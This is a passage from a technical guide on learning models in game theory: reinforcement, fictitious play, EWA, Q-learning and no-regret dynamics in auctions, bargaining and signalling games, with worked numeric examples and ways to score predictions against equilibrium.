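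The modeller can give the player a starting forecast by adding imaginary rounds before the first real one, and can make older observations count for less. If each observation loses half its weight every round, the rival's bid of 5 counts twice as much as its bid of 1 and four times as much as its bid of 3. The best response is then 6. The same three rounds can therefore lead to any of the three bids, depending on the model and its parameters.

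Fictitious play is fairly easy to apply in this auction, even though the rival's value is hidden. The bidder never sees the rival's whole strategy, but it needs only the overall frequency of each bid. Fictitious play is harder to apply to bargaining over several moves, because players never learn how the other side would have replied to a different offer. Roth and Erev ruled it out for their games for this reason.

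### One formula for both

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, combined the two approaches. In *experience-weighted attraction* (EWA), each action j has an attraction A(j), and a number N measures how much experience lies behind the attractions. After each round,

new N = ρ × N + 1

new A(j) = [φ × N × A(j) + w(j) × π(j)] / new N

Here π(j) is what action j earned or would have earned in the round. The weight w(j) is 1 for the action the player used and δ for all the others. The parameters do the following:

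- δ sets how much the payoffs of unchosen actions count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as real payoffs).
- φ is the fraction of old attractions that survives each round.
- ρ is the fraction of the old experience weight that survives. When ρ is 0, attractions are running totals. When ρ equals φ, they are averages.

The modeller also has to choose starting values for A and N, and a rule that turns attractions into probabilities. The usual rule is logit, as in quantal response equilibrium, but with attractions in place of expected payoffs.

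Setting δ and ρ to 0 gives pure reinforcement. Setting δ to 1 and ρ equal to φ gives fictitious play, which discounts older observations if φ is below 1. The table applies the formula to the three rounds, with φ and all starting values set to 1.

| δ | ρ | Attractions of 2, 4 and 6 | Favoured bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7, 5, 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 7, 7, 4 | 2 and 4 tie |
| 1 | 0 | 7, 9, 7 | 4 |
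| 1 | 1 | 1.75, 2.25, 1.75 | 4 |

The third row counts the payoffs of unchosen bids in full. The last row divides those totals by 4, for the three rounds plus one round's worth of starting experience. Dividing keeps the bids in the same order but shrinks the differences between them, so the logit rule gives the highest-scoring bid a lower probability than it would with the undivided totals. The predicted probabilities therefore don't depend on δ alone.

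Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of the data from three sets of experiments with people and tested them on the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people seem to have learned from payoffs they missed but given them about half the weight of payoffs they received. Estimates of φ were between about 0.8 and 1, and estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to φ.

With δ at 0.5, bids of 2 and 4 tie in the example. Lowering φ from 1 to 0.9 breaks the tie in favour of 2, by 6.1 to 5.8, because that bid's profit is more recent. A small error in a parameter could therefore change which bid ranks first, so an analyst would do better to forecast the probability of each bid than to predict a single one.

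The value of δ can also affect whether a market reaches equilibrium. Pouget's *Adaptive Traders and the Design of Financial Markets* uses Camerer and Ho's framework to compare two market designs with the same equilibrium outcomes. Belief-based traders reached equilibrium in both designs, but reinforcement learners reached it in only one.

### Q-learning

An analyst who has the code of a trading algorithm doesn't need to estimate its learning rule. In Q-learning, the agent observes a situation s, takes an action a, earns r and then finds itself in situation s′. It updates its estimate Q of the action's value by

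new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q in s′]

The learning rate α sets how far each result moves the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much future profit counts. The agent occasionally explores by picking a random action instead of the one with the highest estimate.

With α at 0.5, γ at 0 and all estimates starting at 1, the estimate for the bid of 4 rises to 2.5 after the first round and falls to 1.25 after the third. The bid of 2 ends at 3.5 and the bid of 6 stays at 1, so the agent bids 2 unless it explores. Like Roth and Erev's model, the basic algorithm updates only the chosen bid. A loss, which earns nothing, leaves a propensity in their model unchanged because a propensity is a total, but it halves the Q estimate here because the estimate is a kind of average.

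Starting estimates can matter even more than they do in Roth and Erev's model. If they all started at 10, the three rounds would leave them at 8, 3.5 and 10, and the agent would next try 6, the only bid whose estimate hadn't fallen. A high discount factor can prolong the effect. With γ at 0.95, a bid that earns 2.67 on average should eventually have an estimate of about 53, because the estimate includes profits from all later rounds. An estimate that starts far from its eventual level takes a long time to reach it. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes two Q-learners whose bids stayed collusively low when their estimates started high, but reached equilibrium when the estimates started at zero. Lowering the discount factor also brought the bids closer to equilibrium.

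Some agents learn using both a language model and a fixed formula. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) simulates traffic with such agents. The language model reads about the day's journeys and flags the routes that went well, and the formula then raises the probabilities of those routes. An analyst can read the speed of learning from the formula, but has to run tests to find out which outcomes the language model flags as successes.

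### Carrying lessons from one type to another

So far the bidder's value has always been 8. When the value changes from round to round, the modeller has to decide which past rounds are relevant to the next.

The simplest solution is a separate table of propensities or estimates for each value. This is how a model with no beliefs can still respond to its own type. Against a rival that bids 1, 3 and 5 equally often, the average payoffs are:

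| Own value | Bid 2 | Bid 4 | Bid 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.67 | −1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 6.67 | 8 |

A learner that tries every bid often enough at each value will tend to favour 2 when its value is 5, 4 when it is 8 and 6 when it is 14, without having to forecast anything. Roth and Erev's rule needs an adjustment for bids above the bidder's value, because a loss could make a propensity negative. In reinforcement learning, a rule that links each value to a bid is called a *policy*, and *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this idea to recast auctions so that agents can learn equilibrium strategies through repeated play.

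Separate tables also reflect any correlation between a bidder's type and its rival's. If the two companies' values tend to rise together, as in the resale-market case, the agent's table for high values will contain more losses at any given bid than its table for low values. A fictitious player would miss this correlation if it pooled the rival's bids from all rounds into one forecast.

*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) reports simulations in which each bidder valued the item at either 0 or 1 and ran a separate learning algorithm for each value. With two bidders, their average behaviour came very close to Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

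With only two values, separate tables slow learning only a little. If there are 100 equally likely values, each table gets an update about once every 100 auctions. After three rounds at a value of 8, our bidder would still have learned nothing about what to bid at a value of 4.

The bidder would learn much faster with one shading factor for all values. The bids of 2, 4 and 6 are a quarter, a half and three-quarters of its value of 8. If the bidder reinforces these fractions instead of the bids themselves, the propensities of 7, 5 and 1 apply at every value, and with a value of 4 its most likely bid is 1. Using one factor does no harm when the best fraction is the same for every value, as in the equilibrium of the server auction with uniform values. When the best fraction varies, high values will influence the learned fraction most, because winning with a high value brings a larger profit.

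Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, tested a more flexible version, first proposed by Daniel, Seale and Rapoport, on the sealed-bid double auction. A buyer with value v bids

y × (1 − exp(−v/y))

where a single number y sets how close the bids are to the buyer's true values. With y at 100, the buyer bids $55 when its value is $80 and $39 when its value is $50. If it misses a profitable deal, y rises in proportion to the missed profit. Suppose the buyer has a value of $80, the seller asks $60, and each missed dollar raises y by 1%. Then y becomes 120, and the bids rise to $58 and $41. One failure at a value of $80 has changed the bid at $50 too.

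After a deal, y falls because the buyer could have paid less. Parco and Murphy call the model reinforcement-based, but a deal makes the buyer bid lower, whereas in Roth and Erev's model it would make the buyer more likely to repeat the same bid. But Parco and Murphy found very little sign that people bid more aggressively after a deal, and missed gains had a stronger effect than actual ones.

The formula also limits where learning can end. No value of y produces a jump in the bids, so this buyer can never reach the equilibrium in which every trade takes place at $50, though a buyer that used separate tables could. An analyst who assumes a smooth curve therefore rules out some equilibria before looking at any data.

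A compromise is to let players apply part of what they learn at one value to others. *EWA Learning in Bilateral Call Markets* (Camerer, Hsia and Ho, 2002) applies EWA this way to the same double auction, with a different bidding strategy for each value. The modeller has to decide how quickly the influence of experience fades as values become less similar. If it fades slowly, players learn quickly but may miss a real difference between similar values, such as buyers' values just above and just below a list price.

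Reinforcing whole strategies gives another prediction. Suppose a strategy is to bid 4 at a value of 8 and 2 at a value of 5. If it wins at 8, reinforcing the whole strategy also makes the bid of 2 at a value of 5 more likely, even though that part hasn't been tested. Roth and Erev reinforced whole strategies, and noted that this isn't equivalent to reinforcing single moves. The number of strategies also grows very fast as values are added. With ten values and three bids, there are 59,049 strategies, but a separate table for each value would require only 30 entries in total.

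Some players never change type. An agent that buys for one company with stable needs may have the same value in every auction, while an agent that serves many clients experiences many values. *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) compared the two situations. Players with private information chose In or Out. Some had a new type drawn every period, and others kept one type throughout and received feedback only about that type. Learning theory predicts that some of the fixed types may keep playing Out, even though this is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player that always stays out never discovers what going in would have brought. More of the fixed types did play Out than players whose types were redrawn.

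The same choice arises in simulations. *Multiagent System Simulations of Sealed-Bid Auctions with Two-Dimensional Value Signals* kept each bidder's information fixed to find the best strategy for each possible signal. If the signals had been redrawn, each bidder would have learned an average strategy instead.

### What the bidder sees afterwards

In first-price auctions, feedback depends on what the seller discloses. *Learning to Bid in Contextual First Price Auctions* (2021) uses "full information" to mean that a bidder sees the highest rival bid after every round. Pure reinforcement makes the same prediction whether or not the bidder sees that bid, because it uses only the bidder's own payoff. Fictitious play and EWA with a positive δ need more information than that.

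A bidder that learns only whether it won can still work out how some other bids would have done. Winning with 4 in the first round shows that 6 would also have won, but not whether 2 would have. Losing with 4 in the third round shows that 2 would also have lost, but not whether 6 would have won. If our bidder counts every missed payoff it can deduce and treats the others as zero, it ends at 7, 9 and 5 for bids of 2, 4 and 6, and favours 4. If it assumes that the uncertain bids would have won, it ends at 13, 9 and 7 and favours 2.

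The modeller's choice between such assumptions can affect how well the model predicts. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* (2000) adapts EWA to games in which an informed player sends a signal and never sees what other signals would have earned. Trying different ways of filling in those unknown payoffs further improved the model's predictions.

Bidders can also calculate what the same bid would have earned at a different value, which is much easier. A bidder who wins with 4 at a value of 8 earns 4. The same bid would have earned 1 at a value of 5 and 6 at a value of 10. The bidder can therefore use one round to update the entry for the bid of 4 in every table, even without seeing the rival's bid.

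In *Contextual Bandits with Cross-learning*, Balseiro, Golrezaei and colleagues (2018) calculated how much it helps to share results across values. They measured *regret*, a learner's shortfall against the best fixed rule from values to bids. With C possible values, K possible bids and T rounds, using a separate learner for each value gives regret that grows roughly as √(CKT). Sharing results reduces this to √(KT) in several settings. On these bounds, separate learners with 100 possible values would need about 100 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret per round. *Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions* (2024) shows that a bidder in a first-price auction can learn efficiently by sharing results, even without knowing in advance how often each of its values will occur.

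A bidder that also sees the rival's bid can fill in every entry in every table after each round. If it weights the payoffs it missed as heavily as those it received, its tables will rank the bids in the same order as fictitious play that pools all the rival's past bids, even though the bidder never explicitly forecasts what the rival will do.

This sharing relies on the rival's bids being unrelated to the bidder's own value. If a strong resale market raises both companies' values, a bid that won when the agent's value was low might well have lost had that value been high. Balseiro and colleagues show that if the relationship can take any form, no method does better than separate learners. They also analyse a compromise that shares results only between similar values. On data from a real advertising exchange, where they expected some correlation between values and rival bids, their sharing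 algorithms still beat the standard methods.

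## Finding games in which the predictions differ

In the two-bidder server auction with uniform values, the equilibrium, cursed and level-k predictions for an agent with an $80 valuation are all $40, and many learning algorithms also end up bidding $40. Bids of $40 are therefore almost no evidence of which model describes the agents. To find a more informative game, an analyst needs to know when learning leads to equilibrium and what can prevent it.

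### What low regret guarantees

Much of the theory relies on regret, the shortfall against the best fixed rule. For a player whose type never changes, that rule is a single action, so after T rounds

regret = max over a of Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

Here uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned against the rival's actual move in round t, and aₜ is the action the player used. The earlier bidder with a value of 8 bid 4, 2 and 4 and earned 10 in total. Always bidding 4 would have earned 8, and always bidding 2 or 6 would have earned 6. The bidder's regret is therefore 8 − 10 = −2, because it happened to switch bids at the right time.

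An algorithm has *no regret* if its average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the rivals do. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) points out that only randomised algorithms can achieve this, which rules out fictitious play. Some reinforcement models fail too. Suppose the cutoff in Roth and Erev's model has permanently removed the bid of 4, and the rival bids 1, 3 and 5 equally often. The bidder then earns an average of 2 per round instead of the 2.67 that bidding 4 would earn, so its average regret stays at 0.67.

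If every player has no regret, then in a round picked at random from many past rounds, each player did on average at least as well as it would have done with any fixed action. A probability distribution over combinations of actions with this property is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose independently. Learners may make correlated choices, because they all respond to the same history.

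The difference can be large. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, describe an example by Feldman and colleagues in which two bidders both value an item at 1 and both know it. In the only Nash equilibrium of the first-price auction, both bid 1 and earn nothing. But suppose that their bids are always identical and vary from round to round, so that the probability of a bid of at most b is

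(1/e) / (1 − b)

for b between 0 and 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Each bidder wins half the time and earns 1/e, or about 0.37, per round. A bidder that switched to a fixed bid of b would win with probability (1/e)/(1 − b) and earn 1 − b when it won, which also comes to 1/e on average. Neither bidder has any regret, yet the average price is only about 0.26.

A slightly more observant learner would break this pattern. Its rival bids 0.20 whenever it does, so it could bid 0.21 instead and win all those rounds. If no player could gain by swapping one action for another in this way, play is in a *correlated equilibrium*, which is a stronger condition. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the two conditions and Nash equilibrium coincide in two-player zero-sum games, which is why regret minimisation works so well in two-player poker.

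With private information, a player must have no regret for each of its types separately. For example, an agent must not be able to earn more by always bidding some other amount whenever its value is $80. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos proved in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) that play then converges to a *Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium*. Ahunbay and Bichler use a version in which every type of every bidder counts as a separate player. The bidders' rules may be correlated through their shared history, but a bid can't depend on the value the rival has just drawn.

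### When learning ends at equilibrium in first-price auctions

Low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, but actual algorithms may do better. The best-studied class is *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose an action if another would clearly have earned more on average over all past rounds. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves that two bidders using such algorithms come to make the equilibrium bid with high probability in each round, rather than just on average. The proof assumes uniform values, an evenly spaced grid of values and bids, and an opening phase in which both bidders bid at random.

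In the opening phase, the learners face random bids, as level-1 bidders do, and the best response to random bids is the equilibrium bid. The learners therefore finish this phase with records that already favour the equilibrium. The difficult part of the proof is showing that they don't drift away from it.

Deng and colleagues drop the opening phase but assume that each bidder's value never changes. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10 and bid in whole dollars. A bid of 0 does worse than a bid of 1, so they learn to avoid it. Once nobody bids 0, a bid of 1 does worse than a bid of 2, and so on up to 9. With three or more bidders sharing the highest value, mean-based learners always end up at equilibrium. With two, the fraction of rounds in which they play an equilibrium approaches 1, but their probabilities of choosing each bid may never settle. With only one, they may not reach equilibrium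 even in this weaker sense, probably because the weaker bidders earn nothing whatever they bid, so experience doesn't teach them to keep bidding high enough to stop the winner from bidding less.

Ahunbay and Bichler ask when a no-regret algorithm has nowhere to go except equilibrium. They find two sets of conditions under which the Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction is unique and matches the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Both require bidders with independent values from the same prior, who use the same smooth bidding rule as each other at any given time. In addition, one of the following must hold:

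- The rules always prescribe strictly higher bids for higher values. Ahunbay and Bichler know of no algorithm that guarantees this.
- The prior is strictly concave, which means that higher values are always less common than lower ones. The rules may then prescribe the same bid for different values.

A learner that trains against copies of its current rule satisfies the requirement that bidders use the same rule, but two agents from different companies may not. The uniform prior just misses the strict concavity condition, although numerical results suggest that the conclusion still holds for it. A bell-shaped prior clearly violates the condition.

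To see why the prior matters, take the earlier example in which the probability of a value below w is w², so high values are more common. At a value of $80, the equilibrium bid is about $53, so even an agent that always won at that price would earn only $27. If both agents bid $0 at every value and the auctioneer chose the winner at random, an agent with that value would earn $40 on average. Both agents would have high regret, since a bid of $1 would win every time. But Ahunbay and Bichler construct cases in which bidders with high values pool their bids at low prices and still have no regret. They conclude that low regret alone can't rule out collusion between bidding algorithms. In all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, they need only mild conditions on the prior to rule out such cases, so these auctions are a poor place to look for differences between the predictions.

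*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) studies learners that keep adjusting their bids in the direction of higher profit. It introduces the Bayesian semicoarse correlated equilibrium, which gives a more precise description of where these learners end up than earlier concepts do.

### Play that cycles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds. Suppose the first player starts to favour heads. The second learns to show tails, the first learns to show tails too, and the second switches to heads. Over many rounds, each player may still show heads about half the time. Feng and colleagues cite a proof that a standard no-regret algorithm does not converge in this game, and that its choice probabilities tend to move away from equilibrium.

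Sometimes the learners' cycling can be detected even in the long-run record of play. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, tie a third of the time and average −2 per round. The learners' play converges to an even mix of the six combinations without a tie, so both average 0. Each learner still chooses rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, as in equilibrium, so detecting the difference requires a record of both players' choices in the same round.

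Private information produces similar cycles when an informed player has to bluff. In a reputation game, an incumbent firm either fights a newcomer or accommodates it. Some incumbents always fight, while others are free to choose. The newcomer sees the incumbent's action but not its type, then stays or leaves. Suppose 80% of incumbents are free to choose, and a newcomer that stays gains 1 against them and loses 1 against the rest. In equilibrium, the free incumbents fight 25% of the time. Each type then accounts for half of all fights, so a newcomer that sees a fight is indifferent between staying and leaving. If free incumbents fought more often, newcomers would stay after a fight, and fighting would no longer be worthwhile. If they fought less often, newcomers would leave after a fight, and fighting would become worthwhile again.

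Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ran four learning algorithms 50 times each on a game of this kind, from random starting points. Three, including the widely used reinforcement learning method PPO, never reached the equilibrium and usually kept changing strategy until the run ended. The fourth, which adds a look-ahead step to each update, reached it every time. With four types instead of two, the fourth was again the only one to reach equilibrium, but it needed at least 6,000 updates even when it started nearby, compared with a median of about 40 in the two-type game. An analyst who knows only that an agent learns by following its payoffs can't tell whether it will settle in such a game.

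In first-price auctions, too, the equilibrium bid at each value is random when bidders have only a few possible values, as in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*. In that study's simulations, bids averaged over time closely matched equilibrium, but individual bidders could still have been cycling.

### Several equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, equilibrium theory doesn't determine which one players will reach, but a learning model with a known starting point still predicts an outcome. Bichler and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on one such game, a double auction between a buyer and a seller with uniformly distributed values. NPGA represents each side's bidding rule with a neural network and gradually adjusts it towards higher profit. Starting from truthful bids, it reliably ended close to the linear equilibrium, which creates the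 most value. SODA uses a grid of values and bids. From random starting points, it settled on step functions with only a few steps. These functions varied with the starting point and even with the size of the updates. When SODA started near the linear equilibrium, it stayed there.

NPGA started from a different point, and its networks can produce only continuous bidding rules, so it couldn't have learned a step function exactly. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that one algorithm selects efficient outcomes and the other doesn't. Both are also methods for computing equilibria, and they use much better information about profits than a trader usually gets. There is stronger evidence that the starting point matters. An arbitrary opening price, such as $30 or $70, should have no lasting effect if agents coordinate on the most valuable equilibrium, but it may determine the price at which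 they trade if they start there and learn from experience.

Sahitaj and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting point in a version of job-market signalling, where a worker who knows their own ability chooses whether to acquire a costly qualification and an employer then sets the wage. In one equilibrium, only able workers get the qualification. In another, able and less able workers make the same choice, so the employer learns nothing from it. All four algorithms reliably reached an equilibrium, and the starting point determined which one.

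Both of these equilibria are *strict*, meaning that every player would do worse by changing its action. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which every signal is in use is variationally stable if and only if it is strict. Variational stability guarantees that some standard learning methods converge to the equilibrium from nearby. In the reputation game, the players are indifferent between some of their actions, so small deviations don't lower their payoffs and they have little incentive to return. Multiple equilibria can also cause failures. In a game with several equilibria in which all types send the same signal, between 16% and 18% of runs from random starting points failed to reach any equilibrium under the three simpler algorithms, and 2% failed under PPO.

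Even without private information, learning can reach outcomes that a stricter version of equilibrium excludes. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*, Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025) studied the ultimatum game, the sum-splitting game from Roth and Erev's experiments, where the stricter equilibrium gives the proposer nearly everything. They proved that a standard no-regret algorithm approaches a Nash equilibrium from any starting strategies, but in their simulations it reached many different splits. A responder offered 40% earns the same whether it would have accepted 10% or insisted on 40%, so a responder that insists on 40% has no reason to lower its demand, and the proposer has no reason to offer it less.

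### Moves that nobody makes

Players may also keep a false belief because they never make the move that would correct it. Suppose a buyer values a working server at $80. It can buy a new one for $60 or offer $40 for a used one. One used server in ten is faulty and worthless, and only the owner knows which. Owners of working servers would accept anything above $30. Offering $40 would earn the buyer 0.9 × 80 − 40 = $32 on average, compared with $20 from buying new. But a buyer who believes that only owners of faulty servers would accept $40 always buys new, so it never learns that it is wrong.

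Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player best-responds to beliefs that fit everything it observes, but those beliefs may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes the outcome, because the buyer would know that owners of sound servers gain by accepting. Bayesian Nash equilibrium allows it only if those owners plan to refuse $40, which would be an empty threat. Sahitaj and colleagues cite older work showing that learning in games with several moves may reach only a self-confirming equilibrium. The people in Fudenberg and Vespa's experiment who kept one type and stayed out were probably in the same situation.

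A player without beliefs can get stuck too. If a Q-learner's first used server is faulty, it loses $40, its estimate for used servers drops, and it may buy only new ones from then on. Regular exploration would eventually correct the estimate, but the operator may have switched it off to save money. An analyst can test for this by making the agent offer $40 for a few dozen rounds and then letting it choose freely again. An equilibrium player would return to its earlier behavior, while a learner might switch to used servers permanently.

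### Types that are too rare

In equilibrium, every type plays a best response, however rare it is. Reinforcement learners get little practice with rare types and lose little on average by playing them badly. If an agent loses $10 every time it draws a type with a probability of 1%, its average loss from that type is only $0.10 per auction. This would barely show in total profit or total regret, so an analyst has to look at each type separately.

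Rare types also make it harder for other players to learn what an action means. Suppose 1% of sellers have faulty servers, and in equilibrium only they ask a low price. A buyer who sees a low price should conclude that the server is faulty. But if 2% of the other sellers also ask a low price while learning, about two-thirds of the low prices come from sellers of sound servers, and the buyer learns to treat a low price as a bargain. If half of all sellers had faulty servers, the same 2% would account for only about one low price in 50.

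Sahitaj and colleagues calculate how close to a strict equilibrium learners must start for convergence to be guaranteed. By their formula, cutting the rarer type's probability from 50% to 1% in their simplest example shrinks that distance by a factor of 50. Their algorithms often converged from much further away than the formula requires, but making one type rare may still help in finding games where learning and equilibrium differ.

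### Learners who model each other

More sophisticated players might form beliefs about a rival's whole strategy, including how it reacts to past play. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who update such beliefs by Bayes' rule and always best-respond to them. It proves that if no player's beliefs give zero probability to something that can actually happen, the players eventually predict each other accurately, and their play then comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, so the theorem covers rivals with hidden but fixed costs. Researchers have since extended it to language models.

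The condition is easy to meet if a rival follows one of a few known rules. If an agent considers ten bidding rules possible and one is correct, it will gradually discard the other nine. The condition is much harder to meet when both sides are learning. Each player's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, so those beliefs have to allow for a strategy that depends on the other player's beliefs. For example, if both players in matching pennies expect the other to follow some simple pattern, each will try to detect that pattern, and so neither will follow a simple pattern. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this difficulty is widespread. If players' beliefs cover a broad range of strategies without favouring some in advance, their best responses tend to fall outside that range.

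The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect two adaptive agents to reach equilibrium. If they do, they reach an equilibrium of the repeated game, which usually has many equilibria.

### A checklist for choosing a test game

- Calculate both predictions before collecting data, including what the learner should do in the early rounds. With two bidders and the w² prior, a learner facing random bids should start near half its value, while equilibrium predicts two-thirds.
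- To test whether play reaches equilibrium at all, choose a game with only one. To test how agents select among several, vary the opening price or the early history and keep everything else the same.
- Include a game whose equilibrium requires random choices, and record both players' moves in order.
- Make at least one type rare, then run the game long enough for that type to come up often.
- Find a profitable move that the agent never makes, require it for a while, and see whether the agent continues to use it.
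- Check what the agent can observe and remember. If it has no record of earlier rounds, none of these games can show it learning.

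## Scoring the models, and what tests on people showed

When equilibrium and learning models predict different play in a game, an analyst still has to choose how to measure which prediction came closer. The same record of play can favour equilibrium on one measure and a learning model on another. Economists faced this problem when they tested the models on people, and anyone testing an AI agent will face it too.

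### Ways to score a prediction

The simplest score is the distance between an agent's action and the equilibrium action. In the server auction, an agent that values the lot at $80 and bids $50 is $10 above the equilibrium bid of $40. Averaging bids before measuring the distance can hide errors, because an agent that bids $20 half the time and $60 the other half averages exactly $40. Distance also doesn't show how much an error reduces expected profit. Against a rival that bids half its value, bidding $30 or $50 instead of $40 lowers the agent's expected profit by only $2. In the double auction, a buyer whose value is too low to trade can be $20 away from the linear equilibrium bid and lose nothing.

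An analyst can instead look at the probability that a model gave to each choice the player then made. The *log likelihood* is the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, and a score closer to zero is better. In the earlier three-round example, reinforcement gave probabilities of 54%, 38% and 8% to bids of 2, 4 and 6, while fictitious play predicted 4 with certainty. If the bidder then bids 4, reinforcement scores about −1.0 and fictitious play scores 0, the best possible. If the bidder bids 2, reinforcement scores about −0.6, but fictitious play scores minus infinity, and no later predictions can raise its total. An equilibrium that prescribes a single bid has the same problem, so analysts usually add some random error to such predictions.

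*Mean squared deviation* penalizes bad predictions less severely. For each round, the analyst squares the gap between the predicted probability of an action and the outcome (1 if the player chose it, 0 if not), then averages the squares over all rounds. With two actions, a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect model scores 0.

Under both scores, a learning model normally predicts each round from the true history up to that round. Ichimura and Bracht (2001) explain in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data* that an analyst can also make the model predict the whole path of play from its starting values alone. The analyst simulates the fitted model many times, with each run responding to its own simulated history, and compares the results with the observed play.

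Suppose a seller with a cost of $60 opens at $90 in the double auction and lowers its ask by $1 a round for 30 rounds. One model predicts that the seller will repeat its last ask each round, and the linear equilibrium predicts an ask of $65 in every round.

| Prediction | Average error, given the true history | Average error, simulated from the opening ask |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last ask | $1.00 | $15.50 |
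| Linear equilibrium | $10.50 | $10.50 |

The first model looks very accurate one round ahead because each prediction starts from the true history. When it runs on its own predictions instead, it stays at $90 forever. It is still useful to an opponent who wants to predict the next ask, but not to an auction designer who wants to predict where asks will end up.

### Why fitted models need new data

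Equilibrium often has no free parameters, whereas an analyst usually chooses a learning model's parameters to fit the data. This can make a learning model look better even when equilibrium is right. Suppose a player in matching pennies chooses heads or tails with equal probability and happens to show heads seven times in ten rounds. A model whose one free parameter is the probability of heads, fitted at 0.7, has a log likelihood of −6.1, compared with −6.9 for equilibrium. If the next ten rounds bring five heads, the fitted model scores −7.8 and equilibrium scores −6.9 again.

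The analyst should therefore fit the learning model on some of the data and compare it with equilibrium on the rest. The held-out data can be later rounds, other players or other games. Later rounds are the easiest test, since a player whose play has settled will keep playing much the same way. A new game is the hardest test, and the most useful if the analyst wants to predict play under untried rules. An equilibrium prediction also needs a held-out test if the analyst adds an error rate or uses the data to choose among several equilibria.

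The same caution applies when comparing learning models with each other. EWA contains reinforcement and fictitious play as special cases, so with its parameters free it fits the original data at least as well as either.

### When the best fit picks the wrong rule

A good score doesn't show that a player uses the model's rule. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players who followed known learning rules, then tested whether four statistical methods could identify those rules from the data. All four had difficulty. Researchers had been using methods like these to infer how people learn, where the true rule is unknown.

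James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for the cause by simulating EWA bidders in first-price auctions. One bidder ignored the payoffs that other bids would have earned and kept only 40% of its old attractions each round. Another counted those payoffs in full and kept all of its old attractions. After 50 auctions with the same random draws, a standard statistical test could not distinguish the two bidders' probabilities of making each bid.

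The opposite problem also occurred when James and Reagle ran bidders with identical parameters 999 times, with fresh random draws each time. If the bidders forgot nothing and counted missed payoffs in full, the test wrongly indicated different parameters in up to 99% of runs, depending on a third parameter. Small differences in early luck had led bidders with the same rule to form very different habits.

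When players are at equilibrium, it can be impossible to infer their learning rule from their play. Ichimura and Bracht consider matching pennies with experience-weighted attraction (EWA) players who choose by the logit rule. If the precision λ is zero, the players choose each side with equal probability, which is also the equilibrium. The other parameters then have no effect on play, so they can't be estimated from any amount of data. Even when λ is positive, a long record adds little information about the players' starting values if old experience fades. Estimating those values requires data on more players rather than more rounds.

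Treating all players as the same representative player can also drive a study's conclusions, according to a finding by Wilcox cited in Fudenberg and Levine's *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009). Suppose half the bidders always bid $20, half always bid $40, and none of them ever learns. Fitting a single model to all of them would show that people who have earned money with a bid of $20 tend to bid $20 again, which looks just like reinforcement. In a later experiment, reported in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon found support for the idea that players also change their decision rule over time.

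How much the choice between two rules matters depends on what they are used for. If both produce the same bids in an auction, either can be used to forecast that auction. But if the seller starts publishing the losing bids, the rules may produce different bids, and an analyst who had picked the wrong one would only find out then.

### Hiding what you know

*Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games* (Feltovich, 2000) compared equilibrium with both kinds of learning in games where one player has private information and moves more than once. *Using or Hiding Private Information* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) describes an equivalent version of Feltovich's two-round game. Chance picks one of two payoff tables with equal odds, and only the informed player knows which. Each cell shows the informed player's payoff, and the opponent gets the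 rest of the 10 points.

| Informed player's choice | Table A: opponent plays Left | Table A: opponent plays Right | Table B: opponent plays Left | Table B: opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In a single round, the informed player should choose Top in table A and Bottom in table B, which earns it 5 on average because the opponent has to guess the table. But the pair play the same table twice, and the opponent sees the first choice. If the informed player always starts with its best single-round choice, it reveals the table, earns nothing in the second round and averages 5 in total.

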